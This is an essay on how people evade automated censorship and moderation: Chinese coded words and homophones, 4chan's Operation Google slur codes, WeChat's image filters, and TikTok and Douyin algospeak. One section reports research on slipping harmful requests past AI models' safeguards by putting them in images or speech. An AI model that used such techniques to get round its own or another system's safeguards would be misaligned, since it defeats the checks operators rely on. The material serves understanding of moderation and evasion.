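A coded word is useful only if enough people understand it, and by then the censors probably do too. One example is "May 35th", which means June 4, four days after May 31. China Digital Times' *Word of the Week*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese internet slang, explains that users adopted the phrase because "64" and "June 4th" had become sensitive. It is unclear who used it first, but the novelist Yu Hua wrote about the "spirit of May 35th" in the *New York Times* in 2011.

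By June 2012, Weibo was blocking searches for the number 35. China Digital Times' *Sensitive Words* (2012) lists it in both figures and characters, and notes that users were calling the anniversary May 35th. The site's glossary entry dates this block to June 2013, a year too late. In June 2013, Ng found three spellings of "May 35th" among the blocked searches, along with "April 65th" and "March 96th", which also count forward to 4 June. The phrase was also blocked on 27 May 2014, according to the Independent Chinese PEN Center's *Sensitive Words*. A list that The Next Web (2014) published on the anniversary includes it next to "2 to the power of 6", another way to write 64.

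So the phrase was probably on a blocklist within about a year of appearing in a major newspaper, and it may have been blocked even before it appeared there. But it did not become useless everywhere at once, because Chinese companies' blocklists overlap so little. Users also kept inventing alternatives. According to Global Voices, an international network of bloggers and translators, Citizen Lab has identified more than 3,500 blocked terms about June 4 on seven platforms since 2009, and coded expressions are one of the three main categories.

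A post that gets past a keyword filter can still be deleted later. Global Voices' *China's censored histories* (2019) reports 1,256 posts about June 4 that Weibo censored between 2012 and 2018, many within half an hour. Human reviewers can recognise a date that isn't on a word list.

Weibo blocked very broad terms to catch these codes. A block on "35" affects every search that contains the number. The 2012 list also includes the digits 4, 6, 8 and 9 in several forms, and the words "today", "yesterday" and "tomorrow". Language Log's *Banned in Beijing* (2014) shows that "today" was blocked again in 2014, along with the English word "anniversary". The censors also reacted to coincidences. On 4 June 2012, the Shanghai stock index happened to fall by 64.89 points, which reads as the date of the killings. According to PRI, the American public radio organisation, the censors soon blocked "index",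 "stock market" and "fall".

"Grass Mud Horse" began as a vulgar pun on three characters, *cǎo ní mǎ*, that sound like "fuck your mother" in different tones. Global Voices (2009) reported that the phrase appeared in early January 2009 in a spoof article about ten legendary creatures, apparently in response to a government campaign against pornography. In the story, the horse lives in a desert with an equally obscene name and fights an invasion of river crabs. By 11 March, a children's song about the horse had drawn nearly 1.4 million viewers on YouTube and shops were selling dolls of it, according to a *New York Times* report forwarded to a mailing list in *the grass-mud horse* (Mandel, 2009).

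About a week later, officials responded with a notice telling forum managers not to promote or hype anything related to the Grass Mud Horse, including river crabs. The notice, which Global Voices' *China* (2009) translated, said the matter had become political because foreign media were presenting it as a confrontation between internet users and the government. On one forum, a moderator threatened a one-day suspension for anyone who used such words. A user asked in reply why the site didn't simply add them to its filter.

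That question suggests the phrase was not yet on that forum's blocklist, more than two months after it appeared. The notice restricted promotion and isn't evidence that the phrase had been added to a filter. China Digital Times' *Decoding the Chinese Internet* (2015) says only that the phrase evaded the censors at least until it became a national phenomenon. The route from coinage to blocklist is therefore much better documented for "May 35th" than for this phrase.

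A filter could have blocked "Grass Mud Horse" with very few false alarms, because the animal doesn't exist and Chinese has another word for the alpaca that people used to illustrate it. But people bought the dolls and shared the song more because they understood the joke than for secrecy, and a ban gave them another reason to laugh at the river crab, their symbol for censorship.

### Operation Google

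In September 2016, users of 4chan, an anonymous English-language forum, tried to create coded words that would be as disruptive as possible to block. Google's subsidiary Jigsaw had announced Conversation AI, a machine-learning tool against online abuse. On 22 September, in a thread on the politics board, /pol/, users proposed replacing racist slurs with the names of technology companies and products. "Google" would stand for Black people and "Skype" for Jews. Other users added "Yahoo" for Mexicans, "Bing" for Chinese people and "Skittle" for Muslims.

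They called the plan Operation Google. Kantrowitz's *Racist Social Media Users Have A New Code To Avoid Censorship* reports that the aim was to get Google to filter out its own name. Couts pointed out in *Racist trolls are using code words to screw over Google* that the code could not be secret, at least at first, because Conversation AI had to learn that the company names were slurs. Couts expected the plan to fail, because Google didn't use Conversation AI in its search engine and the tool could tell racist uses of "Google" from ordinary ones.

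The campaign on 4chan was intense but brief. *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump* (2016), a study of the site's politics board, found that "google" appeared at over five times its normal rate on 22 September and "Skype" at almost twice its normal rate. The surge was over by 26 September, although both words remained more common than before. Use of the slurs they were supposed to replace did not noticeably change. The effect on Twitter was far smaller. In a 1 percent sample of public tweets, the campaign's most popular hashtag appeared in only five of about 3 million tweets on its busiest day, though a hashtag count would miss tweets that used "googles" as an insult without a hashtag.

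In *Detecting the Hate Code on Social Media*, Magu, Joshi and Luo (2017) collected tweets containing the coded words and labelled 1,048 as hateful and 951 as harmless. Hateful uses in their data peaked around 4 October, well after the surge on 4chan had ended. The harmless tweets included some about Skype calls and one that used the code to warn a racist user that everyone knew what it meant.

A keyword filter that listed the coded words would have flagged all 1,999 tweets, with a precision of 52 percent. Magu and colleagues had deliberately collected similar numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. Precision would be lower in ordinary traffic, where far more people mention Google or Skype for innocent reasons. They also trained a simple classifier on the other words in each tweet, such as "gas", "white" and political hashtags. The classifier caught 873 of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged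 236, or about a quarter, of the harmless ones, which raised precision to 79 percent.

A coded word can look just like an ordinary one, so it can't be added to a blocklist until somebody notices its new use. *Surfacing contextual hate speech words within social media* (2017) describes a system to speed this up by looking for words that occupy the same grammatical positions as known slurs. If "skypes" keeps appearing where hateful posts would normally name an ethnic or religious group, it is probably a coded word. The system can suggest words for a blocklist, but it doesn't solve the problem of how to filter a word like "Google", which also has an ordinary meaning.

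### Chinese campaigns against homophones

Chinese authorities and platforms have also tried to discourage substitution itself. On 13 July 2022, Weibo said it would act against users who spread "harmful information" with homophones, variant characters and other "misspelled words". In the announcement, translated in Language Log's *"Grass Mud Horse" and other homophonic puns threatened with extinction*, Weibo promised more inspections and a better model for identifying keywords, encouraged people to write standard characters, and asked them to report violations. The announcement drew more than 180 million views.

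That same week, users were discussing protests by bank customers in Henan province. Because Weibo was heavily censoring "Henan", some wrote "Helan", the similar-sounding Chinese name for Holland. They then extended the Dutch theme by calling Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, "Amsterdam" and the bank deposits "tulips". Readers could understand these coded words as soon as they knew the theme. A filter that matched by sound might have linked "Helan" to "Henan", but it would also have blocked posts about the Netherlands. It could not have linked "Amsterdam" to Zhengzhou, because the two names sound nothing alike.

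On 11 October 2024, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the Ministry of Education announced a national campaign to standardise online language. In the notice, reproduced in Language Log's *PRC cyberspace authorities fight against bad memes and distorted pronunciation*, they object to distortions of the "sound, form and meaning" of words, as well as invented jargon and the overuse of obscure expressions. Sound, form and meaning correspond closely to homophones, lookalike spellings and coded words. The campaign concentrated on trending lists, home pages and recommended content, where a substitute can reach the most people.

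The campaign's stated purpose was to create a healthy online environment for minors, according to *Regulators launch campaign targeting misuse of language online* (Jiang, 2024) in the state-run *China Daily*. Experts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *China launches crackdown on 'unauthorized' use of language* saw it as an attempt to curb younger users' slang and abbreviations. These explanations are compatible, since most online slang has nothing to do with politics. But a rule against obscure expressions gives platforms grounds to remove a coded word before anyone has established what it refers to. China Digital Times reported that when a state-owned newspaper posted the news on Weibo, many commenters blamed the censors and the large platforms for the coded language.

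In September 2026, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that the Beijing authorities had directed platforms to upgrade their review systems to better detect "new variants of banned material", as part of a campaign against the misuse of AI tools. The report doesn't specify whether the variants were words, images or something else.

No official figures show whether the campaigns have reduced the use of homophones. An article by Zhuang Rongwen, a deputy head of the Communist Party's propaganda department, gives totals for the regulator's "Clean and Clear" campaigns from 2021 to 2025 (translated in Cowhig, *2026*, 2026). In more than 60 operations, the authorities removed 828 million items and acted against 170 million accounts. These totals combine many kinds of content, and even a count of removed homophones would miss those the censors failed to recognise.

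## Moving the message into images

A homophone or a coded word still gives a keyword filter some text to check, but a screenshot doesn't. A computer stores a text message as a number for each character, and a screenshot of that message as the colours of a grid of dots. People can still read the word "bomb" in the screenshot, but nothing in the file records that some of the dark dots form that word.

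A message sent as a picture gets past every entry on a blocklist, whereas a new spelling gets past only one. The sender doesn't need to know which words are listed, and readers see the original wording instead of having to guess it from homophones. To stop such messages, a censor needs software that can recognise the file, recognise the picture or read the text inside it, and WeChat uses all three methods.

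### Reading and comparing pictures on WeChat

Knockel, Ruan and Crete-Nishihata (2018), in *An analysis of automatic image filtering on WeChat Moments*, studied the WeChat feature for sharing posts with contacts. They posted images from an account with a foreign phone number and checked whether an account with a Chinese number could see them. To exclude removals by human reviewers, they counted only images that disappeared within 60 seconds.

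One of the two filters they found on WeChat uses optical character recognition (OCR), which turns a picture of text back into text. WeChat can then apply its keyword rules, including combination rules, to the result. Like normalisation for altered spellings, this single step makes the whole blocklist usable again. OCR can catch a listed phrase in a picture nobody has posted before, but it is slow. WeChat typically took 5 to 30 seconds to remove these images.

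OCR also makes mistakes, which matter more for combination rules because the software has to read every term correctly. If it reads each term correctly 90 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, a three-term rule will work only about 73 percent of the time (0.9³). The researchers also designed 200 test images with lettering that people could read easily but that exploited specific weaknesses in the software. WeChat failed to block 198 of them, but this doesn't show how often it missed ordinary screenshots.

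The second filter compares each picture with a list of banned pictures. It recognised resized copies, and it still blocked 13 of 15 test images after the researchers reduced them to pure black and white. But when they mirrored the same 15 images, it blocked none. Software that recognised the face of Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel Peace Prize winner, should also recognise it in a mirror image. The researchers concluded that WeChat wasn't identifying people or subjects, at least in political images. Its picture list has much the same weakness as a blocklist of words, because a new photograph of the same person isn't on it.

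This filter usually acted within 10 seconds, often before the second account could see the image. Knockel and colleagues inferred that comparing pictures takes less computing than reading the text in them. In Citizen Lab's *How WeChat Filters Images for One Billion Users*, Knockel writes that both methods still take a lot of time and energy.

### A fingerprint for live chat

WeChat can remove a Moments post a few seconds after it appears, but in a chat it has to decide whether to block an image before delivering it. Citizen Lab's *(Can't) Picture This 2* (2019) explains that WeChat's server calculates an MD5 hash, a short fingerprint of the image file, and looks it up in an index of files already found to be sensitive. This is very fast, but changing any part of the file, even information that doesn't affect how the picture looks, produces a different fingerprint.

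If the fingerprint isn't in the index, WeChat delivers the image and then analyses it with the two slower methods. If either finds a problem, WeChat adds the fingerprint to the index. In the tests, a new file always got through the first time, but when the researchers sent it again seconds later, it didn't arrive. One delivery is enough to get a message to a friend, but it doesn't help much if a thousand people want to forward the same file.

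| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| File fingerprint | Exact copies of a file already found to be sensitive | Any new or altered file, the first time | None that users would notice |
| Visual similarity | Close copies of a listed picture | New pictures of the same subject, and some altered copies | Up to 10 seconds |
| OCR | Listed words in any picture, including new ones | Text the software can't read, and wording that isn't on the list | 5 to 30 seconds |

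WeChat's Android app sometimes re-saves a picture in a standard way before sending it. This is another form of normalisation, and it strengthens the fingerprint check because files that differ only in hidden information become identical. The Windows app sent the original file unchanged, so whether an image got through could depend on the sender's device.

The researchers also showed that the check does not depend on what the picture shows. They used about five hours of computing to alter a banned picture of Liu Xiaobo and Citizen Lab's own logo so that both files had the same fingerprint. After they sent the picture of Liu, WeChat also blocked the logo. Such a false alarm is unlikely to happen by accident, because someone has to prepare both files.

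Like blocklists of words, the index can contain outdated entries. On 30 May 2019, five days before the 30th anniversary of the 1989 killings, new copies of the photograph of a man facing a column of tanks got through in one-to-one WeChat chats. WeChat still blocked an older copy, apparently because it had removed the photograph from its picture list but left the older copy's fingerprint in the index.

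WeChat filtered images more heavily when the audience was larger. Of 111 images that it blocked somewhere, it blocked 109 in group chats and 109 on Moments, but only 36 in one-to-one chats. An earlier test had found much less filtering in group chats than on Moments, probably because the researchers had sent many images only once, which only added them to the index.

To see what kinds of images were banned, the researchers uploaded pictures from deleted WeChat articles to Qzone, a blogging service from the same company. They found 212 different blocked images, of which 75 concerned the Chinese government and 60 concerned particular events. The largest group of event images, 24, related to a scandal at the Supreme People's Court, and almost all were copies of a letter attributed to one of its judges. Other blocked images included a photograph of the primatologist Jane Goodall with a young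 chimpanzee and presentation slides about the trade war with the United States.

For many deleted articles, the company blocked every picture, including harmless ones. The researchers suspect that it takes pictures for its blocklist from sensitive articles. But they sampled only pictures from deleted articles, so they can't tell how much of the list comes from elsewhere.

### The "whistle-giver" interview

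In March 2020, WeChat users tried many ways of encoding a single censored interview. In it, Ai Fen, head of the emergency department at Wuhan Central Hospital, described how the hospital had reprimanded her for spreading rumours after she shared a test report about a SARS-like virus with other doctors at the end of December 2019. The magazine *People* published the interview on 10 March under the headline "The Whistle-Giver", and the authorities quickly had it deleted.

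Readers reposted it as screenshots and PDFs. According to the South China Morning Post's *Censored coronavirus news shows up again as emoji*, they also posted it in emoji, Morse code, braille, Mao Zedong's calligraphy and Sindarin, a language J.R.R. Tolkien invented for his elves. Others wrote the text backwards or put it behind QR codes. China Digital Times reported that some people shared voice recordings of it.

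Several of these versions were still text, but like a picture, they contained none of the original phrases for a blocklist to match. Some would be easy to undo. With one rule to reverse the text, the whole blocklist would work again on backward text. But censors needed a different solution for each encoding, and users kept producing new ones. A PDF offered less protection than it might seem, because WeChat also scans documents for sensitive text, according to Citizen Lab.

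The best counts come from *Relay activism and the flows of contentious publicness on WeChat* (Sun and Wright, 2024). Sun and Wright found 15,806 articles posted by public WeChat accounts between 10 and 20 March that contained Ai Fen's name or one of two versions of the headline. In a random sample of about 1,600, 81 percent were directly about the affair, which suggests almost 12,800 such articles in total. The daily number rose from 477 on 10 March to 2,898 on 12 March, then stayed above 1,000. At least 867 articles had more than 10,000 views.

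These numbers measure the scale of the protest better than the success of the encodings. The researchers searched for keywords, so they would have missed a Morse code version with a disguised title, just as a keyword filter would. One title in their examples gave the headline only as "fa XX de X". The total also includes comments on the affair and calls to dismiss the hospital's party chief. Sun and Wright cite a separate collection that lists 108 versions of the interview itself.

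Nobody seems to have measured whether encoded copies of the essay lasted longer than plain ones. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese Evade Social Media Censors to Repost Doctor's Banned Virus Essay* reported that some copies disappeared within minutes while others were visible hours later, and that the distortions made some hard to read. Few people could have read 8,000 characters in Morse code. Many of these versions worked mainly as a protest, which anyone could understand without decoding the text.

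The government eased its censorship of the interview on 15 March. The reposts may have contributed by keeping the story visible, but public anger over the outbreak was already intense and had grown when another Wuhan doctor, Li Wenliang, died in February. It is therefore hard to say how much the encodings achieved.

### Pictures and speech sent to AI models

Many AI models now accept images and speech as well as typed text. A word list can check only text, so a program must first convert any images or speech. If a voice service transcribes speech before passing it to a language model, an input filter can check the transcript. But if the model processes the sound or picture directly, the filter can check only what the user has typed, which may be just a request to answer the question in the picture. An output filter can still check a written reply.

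Sun and Wright note that audio is harder to censor than text, but the article they cite is from 2014, and speech recognition has improved greatly since then. The main obstacle to censoring many recordings is now probably the cost and delay of transcribing them.

An operator can add OCR for images, as WeChat did. Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026), in *KidsNanny*, measured how much time this adds in a moderation system that their company makes for children's services. On one graphics card, a visual check alone took 11.7 milliseconds per image. Adding OCR and a language model to assess the extracted text raised this to 120 milliseconds. Two other guard models, which analyse the whole image directly, took 1.1 and 4.1 seconds.

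A service that received a billion images a day would need about 135 such cards running continuously for the visual check, about 1,400 for the version with OCR, and almost 48,000 for the slowest guard model. These figures are probably too high for a real service, because the researchers processed images one at a time and an operator could batch them. Panchal and colleagues also run the second stage only on images that look suspicious or contain text.

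In a test of 44 images where any danger lay mainly in the words, their system caught all 25 harmful images but also flagged 8 of the 19 harmless ones. The faster of the two guard models caught 21 harmful images and flagged 14 harmless ones. The slower one caught only 14 harmful images. The sample is too small to rank the systems with confidence, but the results suggest that reading the text separately can help, with many false alarms.

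*Robust Harmful Meme Detection under Missing Modalities via Shared Representation Learning* (2026) reports that OCR often fails to extract the text from memes. AI-generated images cause a similar problem for output filters because the models sometimes accidentally misspell words. According to *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025), a text classifier applied after OCR can miss an offensive word with a small spelling error that any reader would still recognise. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) suggests that distorted or oddly angled lettering may also hide part of an image's meaning from moderation systems.

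A model that interprets images directly doesn't need an OCR step, but it can still miss words. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged*, tested 12 models on more than 4,500 posts that combined a sentence with a word hidden in a picture. Several models read almost every word when it appeared as black text on a white background. When the shapes in a scene formed the word, the best model found it in about 2 percent of cases, while people found it in almost 96 percent.

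The human figure comes from four people who knew there were words to find. Other participants, who didn't know, judged roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of such posts correctly, so the gap in ordinary use is probably smaller. Newer models may also do better than those tested, and extra training on such images greatly improved one of them.

A model that can read text in an image may still respond to it differently than to the same words typed out. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that moving a harmful instruction into an image raised the share of harmful answers by about seven percentage points on average. However, *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) notes that early evidence of this weakness came from 2023 open models, and suggests that safety training may since have removed it. Both could be right if some models have had more of this training than others. Both papers concern the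 model's own refusals, which can still work when a keyword filter has no text to check.

Some newer guard models don't need a transcript. In *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a semantic classifier on 181,000 examples of text, images, video and audio, so that one model can judge all four. But a guard that works well on text won't necessarily work on pictures. In *SingGuard*'s comparison (2026), the best open model scored 0.87 out of 1 on a set of hateful memes, using a measure that combines precision with the share of harmful images caught. LlamaGuard3-Vision, an image version of a guard model family first developed for text, scored almost zero at detecting weapons.

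## Algospeak: adapting to a filter nobody can see

When Weibo hid search results in 2013, it showed a notice, so users could find out which words it blocked by searching for them. Creators on TikTok and YouTube usually get less information. A video may disappear or attract unusually few viewers, and its creator often can't tell whether a word was responsible, or which one. Many creators blame particular words anyway and replace them, writing "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "le$bean" for "lesbian".

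Algospeak is wording that users alter because they believe an automated moderation system would penalize the plain form. They alter it in the same way whether that belief is correct, outdated or wrong, so a large amount of algospeak on a platform is not evidence of a large blocklist.

### Slang, secret codes and guesses

Creators who depend on views usually want every stranger to understand their posts and only the software to miss the meaning. Algospeak therefore differs from slang, which separates insiders from outsiders, and from secret codes, which stop outsiders from understanding. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) describes it as the reverse of classical cryptography, which keeps out human eavesdroppers but leaves the message readable by machine.

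Algospeak can be hard to distinguish from other coded language and from ordinary slang. *Among the New Words* (Hughes, Calhoun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of new vocabulary for the journal *American Speech*, compares it to "anti-languages" such as thieves' cant, which marginalised groups developed to talk among themselves. "Camping" fits that comparison. Americans began to use it for helping someone travel to another state for an abortion after the Supreme Court ended federal protection for abortion in 2022. It worked badly as a secret because people explained it in public. As a scholar told NBC News, "A code isn't a code if you tell everybody what the code is." "Unalive" has become general youth slang, so someone who writes it today may not be thinking about filters.

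Algospeak also differs from evading a known list, where people can leave all other words alone. According to Hughes and colleagues, TikTok, YouTube and Twitch creators have no public list to check their scripts against, so they avoid the obvious words and neighbouring topics such as mental health and race, "just in case". Some disguise words even on Tumblr, which the researchers say doesn't monitor text.

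This caution can be reasonable even if most of the guesses are wrong. Suppose altering a word loses a creator one view by confusing someone, and suppression of the video would lose 1,000. Altering the word is then worthwhile if it has more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of preventing suppression. Chinese companies put too many keywords on their blocklists for a similar reason.

### Restricted tags on Instagram

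Instagram's early restrictions on eating disorder content were easier for users to detect. After an exposé in the *Huffington Post*, Instagram stopped returning results for some hashtags that promoted eating disorders, such as #proana ("ana" is short for anorexia), and put warnings on others. Users could find out whether a tag was restricted by searching for it.

In *Thyghgapp* (2016), Chancellor, Pater and colleagues studied 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014 to find out how users reacted. They found about 40 respellings for each of 17 restricted tags, and the respellings became more elaborate over time. The paper's title is one of them, a version of "thigh gap". Communities that used the respellings had 15 to 30 percent higher participation and support, and their posts also contained more about self-harm.

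This doesn't prove that the restrictions made people more active. Users who learned a misspelled tag were probably more committed already, and casual users may have left. Respelling a hashtag, unlike respelling ordinary text, also makes posts harder to find. Instagram's tag search returns only exact matches, so a person who knows one variant won't find posts under the other 39. The restrictions may therefore have left a smaller audience with a more committed core.

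Gerrard reports in *Community Guidelines and the Language of Eating Disorders on Social Media* (2018) that some users later began to avoid hashtags and other textual clues altogether, which left moderators to judge the pictures. Her example is an image that Pinterest's guidelines present as acceptable because "the focus is on nutrition and fitness". The image has a caption about diet printed across it, and Gerrard asks whether it would be acceptable without those words.

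By 2026, images had replaced some of the coded words. *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) describes videos that use deer and fawns to romanticise frailty. In some of them, the word "accountability" cues viewers to post their height and weight in the comments. If a blocklist included "accountability", nearly all the posts it stopped would be unrelated to eating disorders.

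### What TikTok creators believed

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators in June and July 2022. Fifteen lived in the United States, and their accounts had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. The researchers found the creators by compiling 70 algospeak terms and searching TikTok for videos that contained them. Because this search selected people who used algospeak, the interviews can explain why people use it but can't be used to estimate how many do.

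Three of the 70 search terms returned no videos, only a reminder of the rules or a crisis helpline number. Two were sound-alikes for "suicide" and the third, "ouid", stood for "weed". TikTok had evidently added at least these coded words to a blocklist for its search function, but it may have treated videos containing them differently from searches for them.

Most of the creators had received formal notices for breaking TikTok's rules, always for videos they considered harmless. A queer creator had tried to reclaim an anti-gay slur and said TikTok always removed it as hate speech. Another, who made educational videos about sexual assault, said TikTok had removed a video for harassment after they wrote the word "harassment" in it. Others altered words as a precaution. One book reviewer replaced "murder" with an emoji when discussing fictional murders.

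These accounts come from the creators, who could not see how TikTok made its decisions. TikTok also acts on reports from users and analyses more than text, so the word a creator blamed may not have been the cause. Five creators thought TikTok had shadowbanned them, meaning it had hidden their videos from other users without notice. Three others suspected that creators sometimes imagine this when a video is merely unpopular, and one called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language".

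Some creators added words instead of replacing them. They labelled videos of people in revealing clothes "fake body", believing this would stop TikTok's software from treating the videos as nudity. This could only help if the software used the label when assessing the picture.

Ordinary experience seldom corrects such beliefs. Hughes and colleagues quote a Reddit user who had spelled "drugs" with accents on several letters in about five videos, none of which had been removed. But the videos might have stayed up with the normal spelling too. To find out, the user would have had to post each video with both spellings, like the researchers in the Weibo homophone experiment, and repeat this often enough to rule out chance.

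Many of the creators thought TikTok learned to recognise respellings over time, and several considered new words, emoji or gestures safer. One suggested that the software would never recognise a nod and widened eyes as a reference to sex. The creators also complained about the effort, and one called algospeak a "double-edged sword" because it got in the way of making good videos. Others said their audiences found algospeak funny.

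### Seven ways to alter a word

Calhoun and Fawcett (2023), in *They Edited Out her Nip Nops*, sorted the wording they found on TikTok into seven strategies. The examples below come from Hughes and colleagues, and the last column lists what a keyword filter would need to catch each one.

| Strategy | Example | What a keyword filter would need |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers, symbols or emoji | "qu33r" for "queer" | Normalisation for the letters, and a list entry for each emoji |
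| Changed sounds | "seggsy" for "sexy" | Matching by approximate sound, or a list entry |
| New word forms | "unalive" for "kill" | A list entry |
| A different word | "accountant" for "sex worker" | A list entry, which would also stop posts about accountants |
| Swapped initial sounds | "woke smeed" for "smoke weed" | A rule that swaps them back, or a list entry |
| Reinterpreted spelling | "LeG BooTy" for "LGBT" | A list entry |
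| A word with a similar rhythm and sound | "hydrophobic" for "homophobic" | A list entry, which would also stop posts about waterproof fabric |

Normalisation fully solves only part of the first row. It makes "LeG BooTy" harder to recognise, because lowercasing removes the capitals that show it stands for LGBT. Countering the other strategies mostly requires somebody to notice the new expression, as with Chinese coded words.

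Creators often combine strategies, and they don't use them only to avoid filters. Calhoun and Fawcett found that the practice had spread to videos at little risk of censorship, where people used it to be creative, comment on society or signal their politics. TikTok users copy and adapt each other's jokes, so an altered word can spread even among people who don't fear censorship. In Illinois News Bureau's *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, Calhoun calls the practice "linguistic self-censorship", a term that fits cases where users obey a rule the platform may not have.

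### Altered captions in 200,913 Chinese videos

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, counted altered words in Chinese "movie recaps", videos in which a narrator retells a film's plot. A count can show how often creators alter words, which interviews with 19 people can't. The videos have captions burned into the picture and describe a lot of violence. The narrators usually say the sensitive word aloud and alter only the caption, so the original is easy to recover. This also suggests they expect the platform to check the text but not the speech.

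The sample was 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels. At least 73 of the channels also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, usually with many more followers. The creators had therefore probably written their captions with Douyin in mind. A program extracted the captions, and GPT-4o looked for Chinese characters that creators had replaced with Latin letters. For example, the word for "elf", 精灵 (*jīnglíng*), became 精L. Zhao checked the model's suggestions by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

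About 80 percent of the channels had used at least one of these terms, but only 15 percent of the videos contained any. The true figures are probably higher, because the count left out emoji, coded words such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, and skipped characters.

| Topic | Altered occurrences | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.5% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.3% |
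| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.5% |
| Death | 18,097 | 3.2% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.2% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.7% |
| "Most", "first" and similar words | 10,082 | 1.8% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.2% |

Creators altered words about killing most often, but still left more than 94 percent of them unaltered. Across all 15 topics in the study, they altered about 2.7 percent of sensitive words. About 30 percent of channels altered more than a tenth of the sensitive words they used, and this minority did much of the altering. If Douyin had reliably blocked captions containing the unaltered words, creators would probably have replaced them far more consistently. But the videos came from YouTube, so the study can't show how many Douyin removed or restricted.

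Recap creators probably altered the harmless-looking words "most" and "first" because China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best". Platforms enforce the law strictly against merchants, and the creators seem to have extended the rule to storytelling, where "first" might describe a victim and "last" a scene. Both words are among the 20 they altered most often.

The names of Chinese leaders such as Xi Jinping hardly appear in the dictionary. Zhao suggests that creators avoid political topics entirely because the penalties are too severe to risk even with a respelling. Film plots also give creators little reason to mention these leaders, so the rarity of their names is weak evidence of self-censorship.

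### Commercial word checkers and a denial from Douyin

Some commercial tools claim to tell creators which words are risky. Zhao took a random 5 percent of the captions, restored the original words and ran the text through two popular tools, Cizhua and Check51. Creators had altered 171 of the words in this sample. At least one tool flagged 61 of them, or 36 percent, and both missed the other 110. The 171 are probably distinct words rather than individual uses, because the totals for all videos imply about 4,500 altered occurrences in a 5 percent sample.

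Most of the tools' warnings concerned words that creators had left alone, with 947 such flags from Cizhua and 3,116 from Check51. Cizhua's most common reason for flagging the altered words was uncivil or violent language, while Check51's was a possible breach of advertising law or a known penalty case, which it gave even for "call the police". A company that sells warnings has an incentive to give too many, because a customer is more likely to notice a missed word than an unnecessary change.

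These figures measure how far the tools agree with creators, but neither the creators nor the tools' makers know what is on Douyin's list. Douyin has published guidance for merchants, including examples of algospeak it discourages. Its vice-president, Liang Li, said informally that the restrictions applied to e-commerce and not to ordinary users. He said the supposed bans on terms such as the plain word for money, which many people replace with *mǐ* ("rice"), were "just rumors" from unofficial guides to the platform.

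Douyin has an interest in appearing tolerant, and the denial doesn't show how its filter works. But if Liang is right, many users have been evading a rule that doesn't exist. Douyin also claims that it can moderate sensitive words even when they are altered. If both claims are true, the substitutions are unnecessary for permitted words and useless for banned ones. Creators kept using them anyway, which Zhao attributes to a lack of trust in the platform.

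Advertising offers a partial test of how creators respond to published rules. In 142,036 videos from 70 channels, alteration rates were 1.26 percentage points lower in videos with advertisements, after allowing for caption length and the channel's popularity. Zhao had expected creators with brand deals to be more cautious, because they have more to lose. The difference varied by word. Compared with other videos that the same channels posted on the same day, those with advertisements had a lower rate for words about the police (1.3 instead of 3.3 percent) and a higher one for "most" and "first" (3.0 instead of 2.2 percent).

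The higher rate would make sense if creators took more care with words that the law actually restricts in advertisements. It is unclear why they were less careful when mentioning the police. Only 498 videos contained advertisements, so a few channels could account for much of the difference.

Cross-posting can carry such habits to other countries. A creator who wants one version for both Douyin and YouTube will write captions for whichever platform seems stricter. Chinese speakers abroad then read disguised words on YouTube, regardless of YouTube's rules.

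### Being understood and being detected

Algospeak fails if the audience can't understand it, and it also fails if the software still flags it. Fillies and colleagues express this as a trade-off. Suppose a writer alters *d* words in a message. *U(d)* is the share of readers who still understand it, and *D(d)* is the probability that the moderation system detects it. The writer should choose the *d* that maximises

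*U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*).

For example, suppose that with two altered words, 80 percent of readers understand a post and the filter has a 60 percent chance of detecting it. The chance that the post gets past the filter and a given reader understands it is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If four altered words lower understanding to 50 percent and detection to 20 percent, that chance rises to 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40. If five lower them to 20 and 10 percent, it falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so four is the best choice of the three. The best number of altered words is usually just below the point where most readers stop understanding the post.

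To measure the two curves, the researchers wrote 20 short English sentences containing false claims about COVID-19. They asked GPT-4o which six words in each sentence had most influenced its judgement that the sentence was misinformation. A researcher then altered one to five of those words, starting with the most influential, using each of seven methods. This produced 20 × 5 × 7 = 700 altered items. Seven language models were given two separate tasks: deciding whether each item contained misinformation, and reconstructing the original words.

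The results for GPT-4o-mini show how much the method matters. The figures include fractions of a word because they are estimates from fitted curves.

| Method | Altered words at which half the statements escaped detection | Altered words at which reconstruction fell to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emoji | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Spelling changed into another known word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
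| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Sound-alike spelling | 5.2 | Not reached |
| Unfamiliar spelling | Not reached | Not reached |

Code words were the most effective way to escape detection, but after just one, the model could reconstruct the original in only 40 percent of cases. The model could usually restore unfamiliar spellings, such as those with numbers for letters, but it still detected more than 80 percent of the statements after five changes.

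An appendix to the paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for code words. The lower figure fits better with the result that about 80 percent of statements escaped detection once four words had been replaced. The conclusion holds with either figure, because understanding failed long before detection did. It also holds for the other six models, which missed half the statements after 1.7 to 2.7 code words but lost half the meaning after 0.5 to 1.2.

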